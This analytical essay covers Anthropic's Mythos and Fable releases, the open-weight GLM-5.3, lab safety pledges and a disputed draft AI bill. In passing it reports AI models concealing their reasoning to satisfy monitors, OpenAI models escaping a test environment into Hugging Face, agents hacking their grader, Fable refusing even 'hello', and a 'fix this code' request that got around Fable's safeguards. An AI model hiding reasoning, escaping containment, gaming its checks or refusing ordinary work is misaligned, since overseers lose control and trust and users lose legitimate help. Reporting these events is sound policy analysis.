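Defenders' head start lasted until attackers could get a similar model. In August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. In Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

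How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the test:

- In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Both figures are in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
- On CyberGym, it scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI thinks the best models have nearly exhausted this benchmark, so the comparison means little.
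- On ExploitBench, which still has room at the top, it scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

Together, these results suggest that defenders had roughly four months, from April to August, before a slightly weaker model became available with almost no protection. That is long enough to patch a browser, but often too short for a hospital or power company to replace old equipment.

Nobody knows when GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had acted differently. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, so a public release in February might have helped rivals catch up sooner. But Anthropic also told every competitor that such a model was possible when it announced Mythos in April. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free Chinese competitor as dangerous, although the American government's tests broadly support that description.

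### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei wrote in October that by waiting until June, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the delay suggests that Anthropic cared about more than revenue, since otherwise it would have sold the model at once. Anthropic was in a close race with OpenAI for business customers, and both were preparing to sell shares.

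But four months is probably too high an estimate of the delay. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. If the February model resembled the early version, Anthropic spent part of those months on ordinary development. Anthropic could also use the model internally the whole time, so the delay may not have slowed its research, even though it gave up sales.

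The delay had commercial benefits too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. To work out the net cost, an outsider would need the sales forecast Anthropic made in February for an immediate release and an estimate of how many customers Glasswing brought in. Amodei has a motive to emphasise the sacrifice, and his critics have a motive to emphasise the publicity.

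### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable's safeguards caused trouble within a day of its release. When a user raised a sensitive topic in biology or cybersecurity, a notice appeared and an older model took over. For requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic instead made Fable's answers worse without telling the user. It wrote in its system card, the technical document accompanying the model, that these interventions would "not be visible to the user".

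Anthropic said it wanted to limit how much the model could help AI improve itself. The measure angered researchers. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University said he had seen "uniform disdain" for it. The research lead at an AI startup told Wired that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic reversed the decision almost immediately and made the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong trade-off and we apologize," it said in a statement quoted by Futurism.

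Someone judging purely by consequences could defend the hidden version. People are less likely to look for a way around a safeguard they don't know about, and slowing the race to self-improving AI might be worth some deception. But the measure would also have slowed Anthropic's competitors, so a company would have been tempted by this design whether it was pursuing profit or safety.

If a developer secretly weakens a model's answers as a safeguard, outside researchers can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or has a hidden restriction. This makes their test results unreliable, including those they would use to judge whether releasing the model was wise. An estimate of the safeguard's effects should include the harm it does to outside researchers' ability to evaluate the release.

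The visible safeguards also blocked harmless requests. One user got no answer to a question about mitochondria, and a cancer researcher said Fable refused everything he typed, including "hello". Anthropic admitted that it had been "overly conservative" about biology and said it was working to reduce needless refusals. Nobody has measured how much research these refusals prevented.

A lab can at least measure what its safeguards block by running the same model with and without them. Anthropic later did this with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, trying each five times. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the looser settings for professional attack testers, none were blocked and the model completed 34. This is about the best comparison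 available in this case, but it doesn't cover attackers who disguise what they want.

### The shutdown in June

After Amazon told the government that a disguised request could get around Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the release. The controls barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

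Mowshowitz, writing in *AI #173* during the shutdown, said the trick was to ask Fable to "fix this code". To repair a flaw, a model has to identify it, and the user can then work out how to exploit it. He argued that Anthropic couldn't prevent this without ruining Fable's ability to program, and that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses. If he's right, Fable added almost no risk from this trick. The administration complained that Amodei hadn't taken the problem seriously enough when officials called him.

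In late June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that neither side explained what Anthropic had changed in Fable. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model became safer during the 18 days or officials only came to accept it.

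The shutdown was too short for researchers to learn much by comparing cyberattacks before, during and after it, and attackers could use other models throughout. It did affect defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

The release of Fable also shows how easily a forecast can go wrong. Anthropic's case for releasing it depended on how attackers, customers and rivals would behave. Two weeks later, the most important consequence was a government action, and the White House was asking OpenAI to restrict its next model as well. People who want governments to be able to stop dangerous models might count that as a benefit of the release, though Anthropic can claim little credit for it.

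### What a lab keeps inside

Withholding a model mainly prevents its customers from using it to cause harm. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

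That reply is correct, and it complicates any defence of Anthropic's four-month delay. While a model stays inside a lab, thieves can still steal it, it can escape its test environment, and staff can use it to build a more dangerous successor. In July, two OpenAI models, at least one of which was unreleased, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who may not be typical of either company's staff, but the evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on them.

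A comparison between releasing Mythos and withholding it should count only the risks that differ. Release adds the risk of misuse by outsiders, while withholding adds the risk that a lab moves far ahead of what anyone outside can examine. Inc. Russia says nobody can independently judge the threats AI company employees describe, because the companies keep their models' characteristics secret. It also reports that OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs its models run internally and stops them if they look dangerous. Measures like this reduce risk whether or not the lab releases the model.

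### OpenAI's staged releases

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in stages in 2019. In February it published a version less than a tenth that size, saying people might use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing.

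Many people now remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. The lack of misuse could mean that the model was never dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare, but the first is much more likely because the model was weak. Glasswing had a better reason for delay, since defenders had specific flaws to fix. Anthropic could also withdraw Fable, as it did in June, whereas OpenAI couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

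For Mythos, a more useful comparison is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available by spring 2026. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that an early release of Mythos wouldn't have led to one either, because the version of Mythos that partners received in April was considerably better at building attacks, and OpenAI's safeguards may have helped prevent harm from GPT-5.5.

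The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is less informative. OpenAI planned to limit the model at first to a few government-approved partners, but only because the White House asked. The company said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default".

This evidence favours Anthropic's decision to wait rather than release an unguarded Mythos in April. The model was well ahead at exploitation, defenders used the time to find real flaws, and the company survived the delay comfortably. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic should have released Fable in June. By then a similar model from OpenAI was public, and a downloadable one was about two months away, so waiting longer would have protected people less and less.

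### Whether the race to the top shows up in the data

Amodei defends individual decisions like this one partly as steps in the race to the top. To measure whether that strategy works, one would have to count the practices that spread because of Anthropic and weigh them against how much Anthropic sped up AI development by competing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which is the usual evidence that safety practices spread between labs. Governments were also pressing companies on safety policies at the time. Britain asked the leading companies to describe theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of them would probably have published frameworks even if Anthropic had never existed.

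The same doubt applies to laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires frameworks much like those large developers had already written voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers plausibly found these rules easier to pass because companies already followed similar ones. But California had been working on AI safety legislation anyway, and its governor had commissioned an expert report after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

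In 2026 there were a few newer signs of safety practices spreading between organizations. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety tests, which looks like a small staged release. But the safeguards it then shipped were easy to defeat, so if Z.ai was copying American labs, it copied their delays more successfully than their safeguards. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, is shortening its disclosure deadlines much as Anthropic is. Both have seen AI make flaws easier to find, which is a more likely explanation than one copying the other.

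It is just as hard to show that Anthropic sped up the race. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap could have shrunk because followers sped up out of fear of the leaders, learned from the leaders' outputs, or found better methods. Whichever explanation is right, we still wouldn't know how far behind the followers would be without Anthropic.

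Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so the disagreement is about how much. Supporters can list the policies and laws that followed Anthropic's example, but any acceleration would be spread across the unpublished schedules of a dozen companies. People who judge by what they can see will therefore tend to overrate the strategy.

### Data that would help

Researchers could learn something about whether Anthropic's safety practices spread to rivals, even though they can't observe what rivals would have done without Anthropic. They could list safety practices that are similarly expensive and visible, note which ones Anthropic adopted first, and check whether rivals adopted those sooner than the rest. If they did, general pressure from governments would be a less likely explanation, because it should have affected both groups of practices. The method would still fail if Anthropic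 tends to adopt whatever is about to become standard.

The best evidence about racing is inside the companies. An auditor with access to OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's planning documents could compare their training budgets and planned launch dates just before and just after each major Claude release. If these rivals regularly rescheduled launches for several weeks earlier, that would give a first estimate of the harm. Labs won't show these documents to each other, but they could show them to a government body such as AISI.

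The effects of Glasswing would be easier to measure:

- Partners could report how many flaws they fixed, by severity and date, without naming the software.
- Anthropic could run an older model over the same code on the same budget, to find out how much Mythos added.
- It could offer early scans to a randomly chosen half of the open-source projects that want them. Researchers could then compare how often attackers break into software from each half.

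The random trial has an ethical problem, since it leaves half the volunteers unprotected for a while. But Anthropic already has far more findings than people to check them, so most projects have to wait anyway, and choosing the order of some by lottery would do little extra harm. Projects that run hospitals or power grids could still go first.

Anthropic could also record its forecasts before the next release, including how much revenue it expects to lose and when it expects a rival to catch up, and publish them afterwards. If it had done this in February 2026, Amodei's estimate of the lost lead would rest on a forecast written before he needed one to defend the company.

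## What the record of kept and broken commitments shows

The effects of a release are hard to measure, but a broken promise should be easier to prove, because outsiders can compare what a lab promised with what it did. Several groups have tried this for many companies at once. Their scores need careful reading because some measure what companies disclose, some measure whether they kept their promises, and some measure how good their safety practices are.

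### Evidence for the White House pledges

In 2023, the White House persuaded companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

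OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, and the average was 53. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when they found a company document that supported it, although most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A zero for security may mean that a company protects its model weights badly, or that it keeps its defences secret so that thieves can't learn about them.

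High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they don't make models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

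### The Seoul deadline

Companies made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework, state the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. Ten, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. This tracker comes closer than the White House study to measuring whether companies kept their word, because the promise had a deadline and required them to publish something.

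By December 2025 four more companies had signed, but only the twelve in METR's count had published a framework. Mistral still had none in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline. This is one of the clearest broken promises in the record, yet it has attracted far less anger than Anthropic's rewrite.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

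### Grades for safety

For the latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed.

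The experts graded companies against absolute standards, so a company could keep every promise and still fail. The table shows three of the index's six areas beside the White House scores. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that may match or exceed human abilities.

| Lab | White House pledges, 2024 | Information sharing, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
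|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | Didn't sign | D | D | F |

The leading labs are much better at disclosing their safety practices than at adopting practices the experts consider adequate, so it is a mistake to cite OpenAI's 83 percent as a safety score.

The index has weaknesses. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and it concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It also campaigns on AI policy, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A lab that disagrees with the statement can lose credit without having broken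 any promise, but this one indicator can't explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. One of the experts blamed Anthropic in particular, saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That explanation doesn't fit the dates very well, since OpenAI added its escape clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

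### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Individual cases show how much depends on the exact wording of a promise. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had apparently violated its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. The main dates come from a background document for a later open letter, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*:

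- On March 25, 2025, Google made the model free for anyone to use and published nothing about safety testing.
- On April 3, its head of product for Gemini said there was no safety report because the release was "experimental".
- On April 16, Google published a short report that didn't mention outside testers. One governance expert told Fortune it was "meager".
- On April 28, it added that outsiders had tested the model, but not who they were.

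In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, but it told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

Google's excuse that the release was experimental is weak. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Anyone could use this model for free, so its release was public, and Google had boasted that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins", which suggests it was significant. But the passage sets no deadline, so Google can say that it kept the promise by publishing a report three weeks after the release. Critics answer that people expect a safety report by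 the time they can use the model. That is a reasonable reading of the promise's purpose, though a company trying to meet that deadline might rush its tests.

The Seoul text gives critics a better argument. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company with no outside testers could have kept this promise by saying so. Google had outside testers but wouldn't say whether AISI was among them, even when reporters asked. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, which seems right for the months before August. Its other charge, that Google neglected outside evaluation before the release, is harder to prove because the companies promised only to consider such results "as appropriate".

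Some people who follow these commitments closely still disliked the letter. One argued on LessWrong that Google was at worst third best at publishing test results and that Meta and xAI were far worse. Another replied that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain and that few people knew it had fallen short, whereas Meta and xAI already had bad reputations. Those are sensible reasons for British campaigners to pick Google, but they aren't evidence that Google did worse than its rivals.

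Nolan notes that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". According to Wang and colleagues, the version of the commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example. Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on what "current" meant. GPT-4.1 was covered if the word referred to July 2023, but not if it referred to the day the model was released.

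### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

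The wording gives OpenAI flexibility because it promised the computing power to a problem, not to a particular team, over four years ending in July 2027. The 20 percent also applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of its supply. The promise is therefore easier to keep by 2027, but the refusals in its first year are also harder to excuse.

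OpenAI could settle whether it broke the promise by publishing how much it has spent on this research. Without that figure, outsiders can't prove that it did, but they have good evidence that it didn't treat the team as though the promise mattered. None of this shows up in the White House study, where Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research because it had published some.

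### xAI's missed date

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* duly listed as one. The draft covered only future models that xAI wasn't yet developing. xAI said it planned to release a revised version within three months, which meant by about May 10, 2025. It released one on August 20, after launching its Grok 4 model in July.

"Plan" is weaker than "promise", but xAI had already promised a framework at Seoul. Its draft left out all its existing models and so didn't keep that promise, which made the framework at least six months late. More seriously, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in the finished document connecting xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". At Seoul, xAI had agreed not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. It has now published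 thresholds, but a reader can't tell what happens when a model exceeds one.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 escape clause is a different kind of case because adding it didn't violate OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI included the clause openly, and adding an exception isn't the same as using it.

The Seoul commitments are a stricter test because they contain no exception for what rivals do, so a company would break them by going ahead with an intolerable risk even if a rival already had. But each company decides which risks are intolerable, so OpenAI could argue that a risk becomes tolerable once a rival has created most of it. That argument is consistent with the wording of the commitments but removes most of their value, since the companies made them to limit what they would do under competition.

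One of the institute's experts counted the clause as a rollback, which is fair. But Anthropic had put a similar clause in a footnote six months earlier, so anyone who criticised OpenAI for this in 2025 should have criticised Anthropic first.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Many people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised never to release a model better than its competitors' best. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got this impression from Dario Amodei. The pseudonymous writer Gwern also got it from Amodei, after a conversation in October 2022, and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but give the public only "second-best" ones. Anthropic's first two Claude models fit that policy. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than anything else available.

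There is little written evidence that Anthropic committed to holding back. It wrote in a blog post that it didn't wish to advance the rate of AI progress, but this only states a wish. Some employees later said holding back had been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. One defender said critics were treating a line in a blog post like a solemn vow. Another commenter found it implausible that any company with billions of dollars from investors would keep such a promise for long.

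But Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, came away with the same belief, and others report hearing it from Anthropic's staff over several years. The belief also helped the company. One LessWrong user listed the possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into vague remarks to Amodei deliberately misleading them, and argued that which one was true mattered less than it seemed. Even an honest misunderstanding is serious when a company is raising money to build something dangerous, and under any of the explanations, people should discount the next private reassurance they hear.

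Critics can show that several well-informed people relied on an understanding that turned out to be false, and that Anthropic didn't publicly correct it when it released Claude 3. But they can't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because nobody has produced a dated commitment with terms.

### Samin's dossier and Ngo's reply

In November 2025 the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin collected this dispute and many others into a long dossier and concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He included changes to the scaling policy, secret agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and doubts about whether its board could restrain its executives. He then asked Anthropic's employees how likely they would be to see all this if their leaders were being truthful with them, and how likely if those leaders cared more about winning the race.

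Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done various "shady things" and that someone should collect the evidence. But he thought Samin was trying more to lower people's trust in Anthropic than to understand the company. He wrote that a good critic names a standard of behaviour and compares organisations with it. "Untrustworthy" could mean less trustworthy than other AI labs, companies in general, or most people. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

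Samin replied that a simple conclusion can be accurate, and asked which of his claims were wrong. Ngo mentioned the claim that Anthropic is as focused on commercial success as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but they might differ greatly in how much staff, computing power and executive attention they devote to it, and Ngo couldn't tell whether Samin had checked.

The result of Ngo's test depends on the standard. If the standard is that a lab shouldn't weaken a pledge to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all fail. If it is that a lab should publish its safety results by the day it releases a major model, Google failed in March 2025, while Anthropic has generally passed. If it is that executives shouldn't leave investors believing in a promise that doesn't exist, there is enough evidence against Anthropic to call for a response, but nobody has collected similar evidence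 about private conversations at Google or Meta. Samin's dossier covers only Anthropic, so it can't show that Anthropic is worse than other labs.

The record can be useful without showing how Anthropic compares with other labs. A researcher choosing between two job offers needs that comparison, but an official deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's word needs to know how reliable it is, even if every other lab's is worse. Samin's question about the two possibilities is the right one for the official, and it can be expressed numerically.

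### What a dropped pledge predicts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is 60 percent confident that a lab is the kind that honours costly pledges. Even labs of this kind drop such a pledge 20 percent of the time, because circumstances change. Other labs drop one 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 labs like this one, 60 would be honourers, of which 12 would drop the pledge. The remaining 40 would include 32 that dropped it. So if the lab drops its pledge, the chance that it is an honourer is

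12 / (12 + 32) ≈ 27 percent.

After a lab drops one pledge, the chance that it keeps its next costly pledge falls from 56 to 36 percent. The observer's confidence that the lab is an honourer falls further, because honourers sometimes break their word and other labs sometimes keep theirs. A second dropped pledge would lower that confidence to about 9 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often a sincere lab would have dropped the same pledge. Anthropic's defenders say that politics changed so much after 2023 that even a sincere lab would probably have dropped its promise to pause. If sincere labs would have done so 60 percent of the time, the observer's confidence falls only from 60 to 53 percent.

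The institute's finding that four labs weakened their pause pledges gives this defence some support. If nearly every lab drops the same kind of pledge, dropping it is weak evidence of how one lab differs from another. But officials should expect the next promise to pause unilaterally to fail too, whichever lab makes it.

Lists of broken promises also leave out the promises that companies kept. With the first set of numbers, keeping one hard pledge would raise the observer's probability that a lab is an honourer from 27 percent back to 60. Keeping an easy pledge counts for much less. If honourers keep easy pledges 98 percent of the time and other labs 90 percent, a lab that has dropped one hard pledge would have to keep eight easy ones to get from 27 percent to about 43. Most of the pledges that Wang and colleagues could check, such as reporting a model's capabilities, are easy to keep. Anthropic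 refused to drop its two restrictions on military use when the Pentagon threatened it, and that refusal is better evidence in its favour than dozens of published reports.

### Labs that promise nothing

Suppose one lab promises ten safeguards and delivers seven, while another promises one and delivers it. The second lab has a perfect record of keeping its promises, but the first has seven times as many safeguards.

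xAI benefits from this. It didn't sign the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues gave it no score. It also isn't on the institute's list of labs that retreated from pledges to pause. On pausing, then, xAI has a cleaner record than Anthropic, although the institute's experts gave it an F and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Auditors can avoid the problem by starting from a list of good practices instead of a company's own promises, so that making no commitment counts as a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the twelve companies in roughly this way. On its scale, a company that adopted the best current practice of every one of its peers would score only 54 percent, three times the median company's score.

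## Lobbying and slowdown pledges: the dispute between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. Five weeks later, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill that critics thought would make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked publicly what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered with a list of safety decisions that had cost the company money.

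Labs rarely make promises with dates and terms about what they will lobby for, so most of this dispute is about what the labs say they believe and the likely effects of laws.

### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer. The second was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

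He called his proposal "pacing" and said it didn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
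3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae considered this a serious measure that no other lab had taken, but pointed out that letting others watch isn't the same as slowing down.

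Anthropic therefore broke no promise when it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The consistency standard applies better to the promise about evaluators, which Anthropic seems not to have fully kept. In his review of Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz wrote that labs were doing good things by letting evaluators in but weren't giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic could have foreseen the intellectual property problem in September.

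### How the leaked bill would work

The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

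Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how the government could block a model:

1. An independent evaluator, whom the lab may pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, finds an imminent risk and reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. The department determines that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger has to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
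3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It can't do so itself, and no other federal agency may act independently.

The federal bill would also have preempted, or overridden, state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These rules make up much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The critics' objections

Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than they already were. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Calvin said one provision seemed intended to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could then suspend one, and it would face an "absurdly high bar". It would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the harm. The bill would also require the judge to consider the harm to the developer,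 but not the harm of leaving the model running.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic some credit because other frontier labs had done less. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, which would give the government much more power to write safety rules and shut models down in an emergency. He preferred Anthropic's version on auditors' access to information, but criticised it for not requiring the government to license auditors, who might then compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

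Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill left out harms such as AI-powered fraud. For catastrophic risks, though, the word "imminent" may matter more than the threshold of 50 deaths. The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, and Amodei thought a catastrophic version was at least six months away. So the government probably couldn't have used the new power after the incident that persuaded him the industry had to slow down.

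Whether the bill would have made people safer depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. If Congress would have passed nothing, the states would have kept powers that the bill took away, and Calvin's objection is strong. If Congress would have overridden state laws without replacing them, as some members tried to do in 2025, Anthropic's bill would have been an improvement. Mowshowitz feared that Republicans would use their last weeks in control of Congress to override state laws in exchange for weak federal ones, and he thought Anthropic was helping them.

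Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, made a more specific objection to the bill, based on consistency. Anthropic had written in its June framework that Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. Bores argued that the draft bill was weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's own condition it shouldn't have contained any preemption.

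### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on X two days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay, were too new.

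He conceded the most on preemption, promising to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking because the government could abuse that power, but not a standard so high that the power was never used. He added that the bill left the government's export controls and national security powers intact.

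Cimino also said the harm threshold came directly from California law. The figures do, but SB 53 uses them to define which risks developers must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model. A high threshold does less damage in a reporting rule, because a company that reports too little can still face an emergency order from someone else.

Cimino compared the court process to emergency rules for workplace and chemical safety. Mowshowitz thought this missed the point, because those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. The government had in effect done this to Claude Fable 5 in June, using export controls, though he considered that a terrible way to do it.

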